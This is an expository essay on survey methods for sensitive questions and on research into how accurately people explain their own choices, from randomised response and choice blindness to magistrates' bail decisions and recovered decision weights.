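Researchers can measure concealment by comparing people's answers with a trustworthy record, but secret price agreements have no public record. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way for people to answer truthfully without revealing their own conduct.

Suppose an economist wants to know how many shop owners have agreed prices with a competitor. Each owner spins a pointer that the interviewer cannot see. With probability *p* it stops at "I have agreed prices with a competitor", and otherwise at "I have not agreed prices with a competitor". The owner says "yes" if the statement is true of her and "no" if it is false, without telling the interviewer which statement it was.

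Let π be the true share of owners who have agreed prices, and let λ be the share who say yes. There are two ways to arrive at a yes. An owner may have agreed prices and get the first statement, or she may not have agreed prices and get the second:

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives λ = (2*p* − 1)π + 1 − *p*. Solving for π gives Warner's estimate:

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

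If *p* is 0.7 and 42 percent say yes, the estimate is 0.12 / 0.4, or 30 percent. An example with 1,000 owners, 300 of whom have agreed prices, confirms this. About 210 of those 300 get the first statement and say yes. About 210 of the other 700 get the second statement and also say yes, for a total of about 420, or 42 percent.

Half of the owners who said yes have therefore agreed prices, so a yes does not prove that an owner did, but it raises the probability from 30 percent to 50. Moving *p* closer to one half would protect the owners better, but if *p* is exactly one half, the share of yes answers is 50 percent whatever the owners have done, and the economist learns nothing.

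This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 honest respondents, the standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question. The economist would need about seven times as many owners to match the direct question's precision. The formula also assumes that everyone follows the instructions. If a tenth of owners in both groups said no regardless of the pointer, the share of yes answers would fall from 42 to 37.8 percent and the estimate from 30 to 19.5 percent.

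### A vote in Mississippi

To test whether such methods work, researchers need a sensitive question whose answer they already know. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) used Mississippi's November 2011 vote on the "personhood amendment", an anti-abortion measure declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before the vote found 44 percent of likely voters opposed, but 57.6 percent voted no.

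The researchers telephoned 2,655 people listed in state records as having voted. They chose 19 counties with more "no" votes than support for the Republican candidate for governor would have suggested, because they expected more concealment there. In those counties, 65.3 percent of voters had rejected the amendment. When asked directly, only about 30 percent said they had. Nearly a fifth said they did not know or refused to answer, but even among those who reported a vote, only 40 percent said they had voted no.

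Many of the same people also answered one or two indirect questions:

- **Randomised response.** This version differed from Warner's. Respondents tossed a coin in private and said yes if it came up heads or if they had voted yes. Only "no" voters who tossed tails should have said no, which is half of all "no" voters. Of those who answered, 31.5 percent said no, and doubling that gives 63 percent.
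- **List experiment.** Respondents heard a list of things they might have done and said how many applied to them, without saying which. One group heard four items, and another heard the same four plus voting for the amendment. The averages were 1.54 and 2.11, so about 56 percent had voted yes and 44 percent no.
- **Endorsement experiment.** Everyone rated Governor Phil Bryant, but only one group heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. Lower ratings in that group suggested opposition to it, though turning ratings into votes required a statistical model.

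Rosenfeld and colleagues then compared each method with the official results, averaging over the 19 counties and weighting the answers to make the sample more representative.

| Method | Error in the "no" share, in points | No usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 23.6 too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 14.9 too low | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 6.9 too high | under 1% |
| Randomised response | 4.0 too high | 13% |

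Randomised response came closest, and its estimates were much less noisy than the endorsement experiment's. Someone who sincerely misremembered voting yes would give the same answer with or without a coin. Since the coin removed most of the error, many of the people who misreported their vote when asked directly probably knew how they had voted and were hiding it. The result does not show whether they feared consequences or disapproval.

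Some people apparently did not follow the instructions. In a practice round about whether they had voted at all, everyone should have said yes, but about 8 percent said no. When asked how the practice toss had come out, 65 percent of those who answered said heads. After allowing for people who skipped the toss and just said "heads", the researchers estimated 54.9 percent, which was about 10 points too low but still far better than the direct question. Reflexive "no" answers could also have made the method look more accurate by accident, because "no" was the embarrassing vote. If so, counties with more "no" answers in the practice round should have had higher estimates of the vote against the amendment, but the researchers found little evidence of this.

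The study covered only one referendum, in counties chosen because concealment seemed likely, and only about 5 percent of the people the researchers tried to reach took part. It is still stronger evidence than most comparisons of these methods, which have no true figure to check their estimates against and assume that the method producing the most admissions is the most accurate. That assumption can be wrong because confused respondents can make false admissions.

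### From a vote to a procedure

These methods suit a vote because the researchers can write "I voted yes" in advance and everyone can call it true or false. The gift-shop owner charges a dollar less than her rival, and twice what she paid for goods the rival does not stock. The economist would have to guess this rule before putting it on a card. The owner cannot explain it in her own words instead, because the explanation would reveal what the coin flip is meant to hide. The interviewer also cannot follow up on a yes, since it may mean only that the coin came up heads.

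The economist could divide the procedure into smaller statements, such as "I check a rival's price" and "I start from cost". But each question yields only the share of all owners who do that one thing. If half the owners check a rival's price and half start from cost, the proportion who do both could be anything from zero to one half. Asking about combinations quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways. A survey of 1,000 owners, with a standard error of nearly four percentage points, could not measure how common most of those combinations are. Even a complete list of features would omit how much each one counts and in what order the owner considers them.

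A randomised question is more useful for checking a single suspicion. An economist who has interviewed many owners and heard only about costs could use one to estimate how many had agreed prices with a competitor, though not which ones. This works because owners know whether they have made such an agreement. But an owner who does not realise that her rival's prices influence hers will say no to "My rival's prices influence mine", however well the coin protects her.

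## Sincere explanations that miss the cause

Suppose a shopkeeper's prices follow her rival's without her realising it. If an economist asks why a vase costs $40, she will talk about what she paid for it, and she will mean what she says. Nisbett and Wilson argued that much ordinary explanation works like this, though their thesis is narrower than its reputation suggests. They accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, including what they are paying attention to, how they feel and what they plan to do. On their view, people know these products of thought but cannot observe the process that turned some piece of information into a judgment. When asked about that process, people work out what would plausibly produce such a judgment and report that instead. They get many of their ideas about what is plausible from their culture, so their neighbours would tend to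 give the same answer.

Nisbett and Wilson imagine a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found the obvious answer, and used private knowledge only to check quickly that his worst enemies weren't there.

On this account, people will often be right. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger, because the cause is conspicuous and plausible. The 1977 paper therefore allows that a plausible explanation may well be accurate, even though the speaker did not find it by looking inward. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves out this half of the thesis when it summarises the paper as arguing that people typically produce "plausible but inaccurate explanations".

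### Stockings, detergents and an irritating accent

Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Almost four times as many people chose the right-most pair as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

Most of the shoppers may have been right to deny that position affected their choice. Suppose the two middle pairs got a quarter of the votes each and the outer pairs split the rest four to one. Out of 100 shoppers, 40 would have chosen the right-most pair and 10 the left-most, where an even split would give each pair 25. Position could have produced this result by changing only 15 people's choices. The other 85 could have denied its influence truthfully, and nobody can tell who the 15 were. The reasons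 shoppers gave are harder to defend, because a shopper who praised the knit of one pair had not found a real difference between it and the other three.

Newell and Shanks think even the 15 may have had a point. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed no worse than the best so far. In that case, position only determined the order in which they looked, and they chose by comparing quality. Newell and Shanks think researchers testing awareness should ask people about the information that directly guides a choice and give them a good chance to show what they know. A question about position doesn't meet the first requirement.

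*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) makes the more general objection that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and introspection with both reasoning and looking back. If so, the stocking experiment tested whether shoppers knew what had influenced their decision process, and introspection was never supposed to reveal those influences.

This seems a good defence of introspection, but it does little to support the shoppers' explanations. If the same stockings are rearranged on the table, some people will prefer a different pair. Anyone who wants to predict sales therefore needs to know about the effect of position, and the shoppers could not have told them about it. Nisbett and Wilson may have been wrong to draw conclusions about introspection from this experiment and still right to warn social scientists against asking people what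 influences their choices.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some had learned "ocean-moon", which was supposed to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. There were eight such cues, and on average they doubled the share of students giving the target word, from 10 to 20 percent. Asked why they had said Tide, students talked about their mother's washing or the look of the box, although nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs. Roughly half of those who gave a target word after a cue would have given it anyway, so "My mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation for them. Asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but they could not tell which answers the pairs had influenced. For some target words nobody reported an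 influence, while for at least one, the number of students who reported it was more than twice the number the cue could have affected.

Students in a third study watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His face and accent were the same in both versions, though he may have moved differently when he was acting cold. Students who saw the cold version nevertheless insisted that these features had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated the features. They seem to have reversed cause and effect. The argument used to defend the shoppers is less help here, because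 the students knew that they disliked him.

People also report influences that made no detectable difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting it did not detectably change the emotional impact that students reported, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

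Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants undermine the 1977 evidence. The *Rabbit, Run* study looks especially vulnerable, since asking people how a passage affected them suggests that it did. Nisbett and Wilson conceded the point for studies of this kind, and also that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

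### Comparing participants with outsiders

These experiments all concern mistaken explanations. Nisbett and Wilson also wanted to show that people have no inside knowledge even when they explain themselves correctly. They relied on a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows for this.

Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it said she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then reported how the details had influenced each judgment. Outside observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would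 affect how much they liked her.

The researchers measured each detail's actual effect by comparing the average judgments of readers who had seen it with those of readers who had not. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the actual effects and with the observers' guesses.

| Judgment | Reports and actual effects | Reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
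| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Readers correctly reported what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but observers' guesses were also accurate, correlating 0.98 with the actual effects, because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is not evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have only a general description of the situation. This is a version of the test for privileged access.

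The principle is sound, but each correlation rests on only five data points, one for each detail. With so few, even a correlation of 0.85 would not meet the usual standard for ruling out chance, so a correlation of 0.14 is weak evidence that readers knew nothing. Averaging may also have obscured what individuals knew. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, the average effect and the average report could both be close to zero even if every reader correctly reported her own reaction.

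In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that several of the studies had used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes. They also objected that the thesis defined causes in a way that made it impossible for participants to know them. The effect of the coffee spill, for example, is a difference between two groups, and each reader saw only one version of the file. A reader could notice herself wincing at the spill, but she could not observe how she would have rated the same woman without it.

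Smith and Miller also thought that nothing could falsify the thesis as stated. A wrong report would count as a lack of access, and a correct one as lucky use of a common theory. Nisbett and Wilson did accept that participants who regularly outdid observers would count against them. But Adair and Spinner considered the comparison confounded, which seems right for the judgments of intelligence. A participant might remember what impressed her while an observer guessed it, and both would give the same answer. With observers at 0.98, participants had almost no room to do better. The agreement between participants and observers about liking is stronger evidence for the thesis, because both were wrong in the same way, and people who can see their own reasons should not keep making the same mistakes as strangers.

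In 1980, Peter White proposed that people report more accurately when they remember the events of the process, as one would expect if their reports drew on more than theory. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data, added an experiment with 51 undergraduates, and found no support for it. But an experiment of that size could easily miss a modest benefit, so the result doesn't refute White's proposal. Smith and Miller had recommended asking when people have access to their own mental processes, rather than whether they have it at all, and this seems the more useful question.

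### Divided brains

Nobody can say whether the position of the stockings influenced any particular shopper. To show that a particular person is confabulating, an experimenter has to know what caused that person's choice. Neuroscientists did this with patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. When he had to choose matching pictures from a set, his left hand, which the right half controlled, pointed to a shovel. The snow was the obvious reason, but the half that controlled speech had not seen it. He explained, without apparent difficulty, that you need a shovel to clean out a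 chicken shed.

This shows how easily someone can produce a false explanation without feeling that anything is missing, but it is weak evidence of how often other people do so. Few people have had the operation, and all of them had severe epilepsy beforehand. More importantly, the surgery had cut the main route by which information about the snow could have reached the half of the brain that controls speech. The gift-shop owner may also be unaware of what influences her, but the part of her brain that sees the rival's window is still connected to the part that talks.

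Some philosophers think that people know their own thoughts only by interpreting evidence. Peter Carruthers argues in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge* (2011) that we learn about our own thoughts much as we learn about other people's, but with extra evidence such as inner speech and mental images. Even if he is right, that extra evidence may be very useful. An owner who remembers thinking "They charge $41 across the road" has better evidence about her pricing than her assistant does, though both have to interpret the evidence they have.

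### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch ordinary people giving false explanations. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials he had hidden a second card behind each photograph so he could hand over the picture of the woman the participant had rejected. The participant picked up the picture and explained the choice.

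The 120 participants each saw 15 pairs, with swaps on three of them. The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 13 percent of them at the time. Including every swap they picked out afterwards, even alongside pictures that hadn't been swapped, raised the total to no more than 26 percent. It made no difference whether the two women looked alike. Participants did better with unlimited time to choose, but they still immediately noticed no more than 27 percent of swaps between dissimilar faces. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 percent were confident that they would spot such a swap.

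Some of their explanations could only have been about the face they had rejected. For example, someone who had picked a blonde said he liked her dark hair. Others could only have been about the original choice. A participant holding a picture of a solemn woman might say he had chosen her because she smiled. Many explanations fitted both women. Independent raters, who did not know which trials involved a swap, found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations given after swaps and those given on normal trials. Participants questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but did so in only 5 percent of cases.

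Johansson's group saw this as a continuation of the 1977 work. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues observed that psychologists constantly cited the 1977 paper, but no experimental research programme had followed from it. Johansson and colleagues also raised the more radical possibility that, if invented explanations look just like normal ones, normal ones are invented too and confabulation is the norm.

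The photograph-swap experiment shows that a sincere and detailed manner is no guide to whether an explanation is true, but it doesn't show that people's explanations are usually wrong. A man might choose a woman's picture for her smile. If he is handed that picture and says he chose her for her smile, he is right, even if he read this off the photograph without consulting his memory. If he is handed the other woman's picture and does the same thing, he is wrong. The swap removes what normally keeps such explanations accurate, which is that people usually end up with what they chose. It is also an unusually hard test of self-knowledge, because someone who is mistaken about which face he chose has no chance of explaining why he chose it.

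### People who noticed and said nothing

A participant might also see the swap and keep quiet, in which case his explanation would be closer to a polite lie than to confabulation. According to The Psychologist, Petter Johansson said that interviews after the experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. Newell and Shanks would ask for a more sensitive measure than spontaneous comments, such as making people choose between "swapped" and "not swapped" after each trial. Johansson and colleagues agreed that this would probably uncover more detections, and were sure that most people would spot the swaps immediately if told to look for them. But they wanted to study relaxed, everyday choices, in which nobody is looking for tricks.

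For *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers in Tübingen and Zurich tested whether participants noticed swaps without mentioning them. They swapped eight pictures out of 30, using a computer instead of a card trick, and showed each result for five seconds before asking for an explanation. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

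| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified later | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly identified | 3% | 9% |

People had usually noticed the swapped photographs even when they said nothing at the time. When asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 34 people with a recorded answer mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them. Of the ten participants who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted coming up with reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

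The evidence is weaker for faces, which Johansson's group had used. Participants later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they hadn't objected to at the time. This probably understates how many they noticed, because they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had objected to. Their pupils widened more after a swap even when they never reported it. This might mean they had noticed, but pupils might also react to a mismatch the person isn't aware of.

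*Restoring sight in choice blindness* acknowledges that its results may not fully apply to card tricks, where people have no faulty computer to blame. The open questions asked after the two experiments had very different results. Johansson and colleagues' question about whether anything had seemed odd would, on its own, have added only one detection. People may be shyer about accusing a person of cheating than about reporting a computer error, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were hiding what they had noticed. In three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have noticed more swaps or just been more willing to report them, since an incompetent experimenter gives people a reason to look harder and also makes it easier to complain.

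### Half an hour with the picture face down

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students but gave them more help in remembering. After one of the three swaps, the experimenter left the picture face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes. She had him recall the moment when he first saw the two photographs and describe what he did next: which face he looked at first, what he looked at on it, and how he knew that he had decided. She never asked why he had chosen the face. He turned the picture over only after the interview.

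Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 without them. The longer delay should have made the faces harder to remember, so the interview evidently helped. But these totals include swaps that people reported only at the end of the experiment, sometimes after hearing about the trick. As soon as they saw the picture again, participants detected 8 of the 25 swaps with interviews and 5 of the 48 without. That is still a large improvement, but most people who had just spent half an hour recalling their choice did not immediately object to the wrong face.

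The interviewer also knew which pictures the experimenter had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who didn't know, but decided against it, partly to stay close to the original procedure. They checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but transcripts would not show nonverbal cues such as an encouraging look.

The researchers took the result as strong support for what participants had said about how they chose. Some participants described going back and forth between the faces as in a spot-the-difference puzzle. Others imagined meeting each woman and noticed how they felt. These descriptions may be right, but detecting a swap requires only remembering the face, and someone can remember a face very well while being wrong about what made it attractive. A better control would have been a group that spent half an hour recalling the two faces without discussing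 the decision. Response times give the descriptions a little independent support, since people who said they had chosen immediately took 1.2 seconds on average and those who said they had trouble deciding took 4.5. The researchers suggested comparing the descriptions with recordings of eye movements, which would be a much stronger test.

### Whether confabulation is the rule

The man with the shovel and the students who blamed a teacher's accent are strong evidence that people sometimes confabulate. Many of the people who gave explanations after card swaps might have noticed the swap without saying so, but that cannot account for either of these cases.

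None of the experiments shows that people usually confabulate. To measure how often they do, researchers would need a representative sample of decisions whose causes they already knew. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations that would fool people, and Johansson and colleagues asked people for snap judgments about strangers and then misled them about what they had chosen. People notice many more swaps when the choice is more familiar. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites an experiment in which children choosing between well-known brands of chocolate noticed about 85 percent of swaps.

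Nisbett and Wilson's theory also predicts that accuracy will vary. The gift-shop owner should be fairly reliable about whether an invoice influenced her prices, since people expect costs to affect prices, but less reliable about whether she charges more for whatever she unpacked last. An economist has more reason to doubt her explanation when the likely cause is something shopkeepers would not think of as a reason.

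The accuracy of people's explanations may also depend on how they are asked. In a reply to the 1977 paper, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that many of the failures came from asking people to explain a decision afterwards instead of having them report their thoughts as they made it. Morris and colleagues compared people's choices between homes with what they said about those choices, and found the reports considerably more accurate than the stocking experiment would suggest.

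## Stated weights compared with actual choices

When a shopper picks one pair of stockings, researchers have almost nothing to check her explanation against, because many explanations fit a single choice. If she makes a hundred choices between options that differ in known ways, they can estimate how much each feature influenced her and compare those estimates with the weights she reports.

### Estimating a rule from choices

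Suppose a woman looking for a home to rent cares about size, kitchen and quiet. A researcher scores every home from 0 to 1 on each attribute. If homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, one of 2,000 scores 0.5 for size. She may be using the textbook rule, a weighted sum:

value = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen) + (weight of quiet × quiet)

Or she may be using a one-attribute rule, such as taking the larger home and ignoring everything else. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sums come out like this:

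| Home | Size | Kitchen | Quiet | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.64 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.60 |
| B with a new kitchen | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.66 |

She would choose A over the original B under either rule, so we can't tell from that choice which rule she uses. Once the landlord improves B's kitchen, she would choose B under the weighted sum but still choose A under the size-only rule.

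The researcher sees her choices but not her weights, so he has to infer the weights from the choices. If she takes the improved B, its advantages in kitchen and quiet must have outweighed A's advantage in size, so 0.8 times her kitchen weight plus 0.2 times her quiet weight is more than 0.4 times her size weight. That excludes the size-only rule and many sets of weights. Further choices exclude more. The resulting estimates are her recovered weights, the importance of each factor as inferred from her choices and not from what she says.

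Real people waver, so researchers usually assume that the home with the higher value is only more likely to win. A common formula is

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

where β measures how consistent she is. If β is 10, a woman using the weighted sum would still take A over the improved B about 45 percent of the time, because the two values are so close. A woman who looked only at size would take A 98 percent of the time. Seeing her take A once therefore tells the researcher little, since it is only about twice as probable under the size-only rule. Ten such choices in a row would be more than 2,000 times as probable.

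The estimate can still go wrong. If the large homes all have good kitchens, the researcher can't tell which of the two she wants, and has to vary them independently. The weighted sum is also more flexible than the size-only rule. It includes that rule as the case where the other two weights are zero, so it will nearly always fit past choices at least as well, even if she ignores kitchens. Researchers therefore penalise flexible rules, or test each rule on choices that weren't used to fit it. Even a rule that passes these tests is only an as-if model, which predicts her choices without establishing how she makes them.

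### What experts said about their weights

In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, a thesis on English magistrates, Dhami (2001) traces the practice of inferring weights from expert judgements back to a 1923 study of corn judges. In its modern form, called judgement analysis, an expert judges dozens of cases described by the same few cues, and the researcher uses regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce the judgements.

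The experts' own accounts usually matched these weights poorly. In a 1996 study that Dhami uses as an illustration, Sensibaugh and Allgeier gave nine Ohio judges 48 invented cases of pregnant teenagers and asked whether each girl was mature enough to decide about an abortion herself. The judges reported using all six cues about equally, but in a regression only two to four cues per judge had a statistically significant effect. Students in a 1970 experiment by Summers and colleagues also said they gave the cues roughly equal weight, but their judgements depended heavily on one cue and not at all on another. Most researchers concluded that people have little insight into their own weights.

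Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a regression on 48 cases can easily miss a cue that a judge gave a small but real weight. The Ohio regressions accounted for only 25 to 56 percent of the variation in each judge's decisions, so the researchers too missed much of what the judges were doing.

A deeper objection is that the older studies assumed everyone uses a weighted sum. A tenant might refuse any home on a noisy street and pick the largest of the rest. A regression would give noise a middling weight, which would misdescribe how she chooses. If she told the researcher "I won't live with noise, but otherwise I go for size", he would mark her down for an accurate answer because it didn't match the regression. Morris and colleagues think this mistake led earlier researchers to misjudge how much people know about how they decide.

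People may also mean something different by "important". A judge who remembers considering all six cues at some point may call them all important, though only two or three affected any given decision.

### Bail in English courts

Magistrates in England and Wales, most of them unpaid volunteers without law degrees, decide whether to release a defendant until the next hearing, with or without conditions, or keep them in custody. The Bail Act 1976 directs magistrates to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and community ties, and the strength of the prosecution's case. Due process requires them to consider all of these.

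Dhami gave 81 magistrates invented cases described by nine cues. Four came from the Act, and the others included the defendant's gender and race and what the prosecution had asked for. From each magistrate's decisions on 27 cases, Dhami fitted three rules. One was a weighted sum with a threshold. Another counted the cues that pointed towards a punitive decision, meaning conditions or custody. The third, which Dhami called the Matching Heuristic, works through the cues in order:

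1. Look at the cue that ranks first for this magistrate.
2. If it has its critical value, such as a serious offence, predict a punitive decision and stop.
3. Otherwise look at the next cue, up to a maximum number that is also fitted to the magistrate's decisions.
4. If none of those cues has its critical value, predict unconditional bail.

For three-quarters of the magistrates, the best version of the rule used only one cue. One magistrate's fitted rule used only the offence, and predicted unconditional bail if the offence was minor and a punitive decision if it was not.

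The magistrates had also ranked the nine cues by importance. The average correlation between their rankings and the fitted ones was 0.09. Of the 61 magistrates whose fitted rule used one cue, 13 had ranked that cue first. Even these matches may be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the offence appeared in the fitted rules of 18 of the 81 magistrates, and the number of matches might have been similar if every magistrate had ranked it first. Judging by their decisions, the magistrates as a group seemed to rank the cues from the Act too high and the others too low.

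Some of the gap between what the magistrates said and what they did probably comes from measurement, even though it looks like a clear case of officials giving the approved account while doing something else. The fitted rankings were rough. They depended on how often a magistrate had been punitive towards, say, male defendants, and a cue with 14 punitive decisions out of 18 would outrank one with 13. If the rankings had been pure noise, each cue would have landed near the middle on average, and the legal cues would have looked over-reported even if every magistrate had described himself perfectly. The rankings weren't all noise, because the Matching Heuristic correctly predicted about 66 percent of decisions on seven further cases, compared with about half for a coin toss.

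Any remaining gap may not be confabulation, since no magistrate could comfortably admit to treating men more harshly than women. While Dhami was designing the study, the chairman of one bench wrote to object that it was "bringing race into it".

### The dispute over the fitted rule

*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) extended the work to real hearings in two courts. The simple rule again predicted decisions better than the weighted one. The courts appeared to be "passing the buck", because the cues that mattered were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

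Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, applied the first study's method of comparing the rules to simulated decisions and showed that the conclusions drawn from it were not valid. One problem was that the Matching Heuristic could choose how many cues to use, whereas the weighted sum had to use all nine, which gave the heuristic more freedom to fit the data. Even so, the two were practically level on the 27 cases used for fitting, at 74.0 and 73.6 percent. The heuristic led by 65.6 percent to 59.3 on the held-back cases, but there were only seven of these per magistrate.

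Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared simple rules with weighted sums more fairly, using 639 files from two Israeli traffic judges. They let the number of cues vary in both kinds of rule, fitted the rules to half the files and tested them on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. The best versions of each did about equally well, predicting roughly 60 percent of sentences correctly when chance would give 50. But the simple rule used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted sum used six to nine.

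A tie like this makes a judge's self-report hard to grade. If he says that he weighs everything up, he is right according to one rule and wrong according to another that predicts his sentences equally well. One of the two judges also seemed to respond to combinations of features. He severely punished 89 percent of Arab defendants who failed to appear in court, a much higher proportion than for Arab defendants who appeared or Jewish defendants who didn't. It would have been interesting to compare this pattern with his own description of his sentencing, but both judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

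### A hundred choices and nine attributes

Morris and colleagues designed their studies to avoid several of these problems. After exclusions, their five studies had 1,144 participants, drawn from American samples representative by age, race and gender. In the first three studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films, described by nine attributes in a table. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. They were told to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would be asked about it. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants who chose between films had to watch the trailer for one of their picks afterward.

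Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how far each one matched what they had done:

- choosing on a single attribute;
- treating every attribute they considered as equally important;
- noticing only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much.

The shortcuts combine into six possible methods, including the full weighted sum, which uses none of them. The researchers estimated each person's method instead of assuming it, and penalised the more flexible methods. Only 40 percent of participants used the full weighted sum. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated deciders whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 percent of them.

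| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of stated and recovered weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations compare the nine weights a person stated with the nine recovered from that person's choices. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute and could get a correlation of 1 by naming it, but accuracy stayed high when they were excluded.

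People knew less about their methods. They correctly reported which of the six they had used far more often than random guessing would have, which is about 17 percent of the time. But they did about as well as if everyone had claimed to use the full weighted sum, which would have been right for about 40 percent of them. A better sign of knowledge is that people who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not.

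Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. People's questionnaire ratings of their own insight did not predict their accuracy, so a person's claim to understand herself is weak evidence that her self-reports are accurate.

The researchers also described the home-choice task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to guess the results. Their average guess for the correlation was 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. Their average guess about the method, 36 percent, was almost exactly right. They had apparently relied too heavily on the older findings about weights.

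### What the observers could not work out

Nisbett and Wilson thought people could often guess the causes of their choices from common knowledge, so high accuracy alone would not contradict their view. Participants might also have noticed that they kept picking the bigger home. In the last two of the five studies, Morris and colleagues therefore paired each of 421 new participants, the observers, with a decider who had already made the choices. The observers saw the same pairs of options, learned which one the decider had chosen and clicked the same button. They then answered the same questions about the decider and, unlike the deciders, were paid more for greater accuracy.

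The deciders still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so the observers averaged roughly 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also more likely to report the whole method correctly, though this difference was smaller and less certain.

The observers could see the choices and presumably knew as much as anyone about why people like big kitchens, so the deciders must have had another source of information. The comparison does not establish that this source was introspection. A woman who once lived above a bar may know that she can't stand noise and therefore report a high weight for quiet, without having noticed anything about her thinking during the task. A strict test of privileged access requires the decider and the observer to be equally informed, but her observer does not know about the bar.

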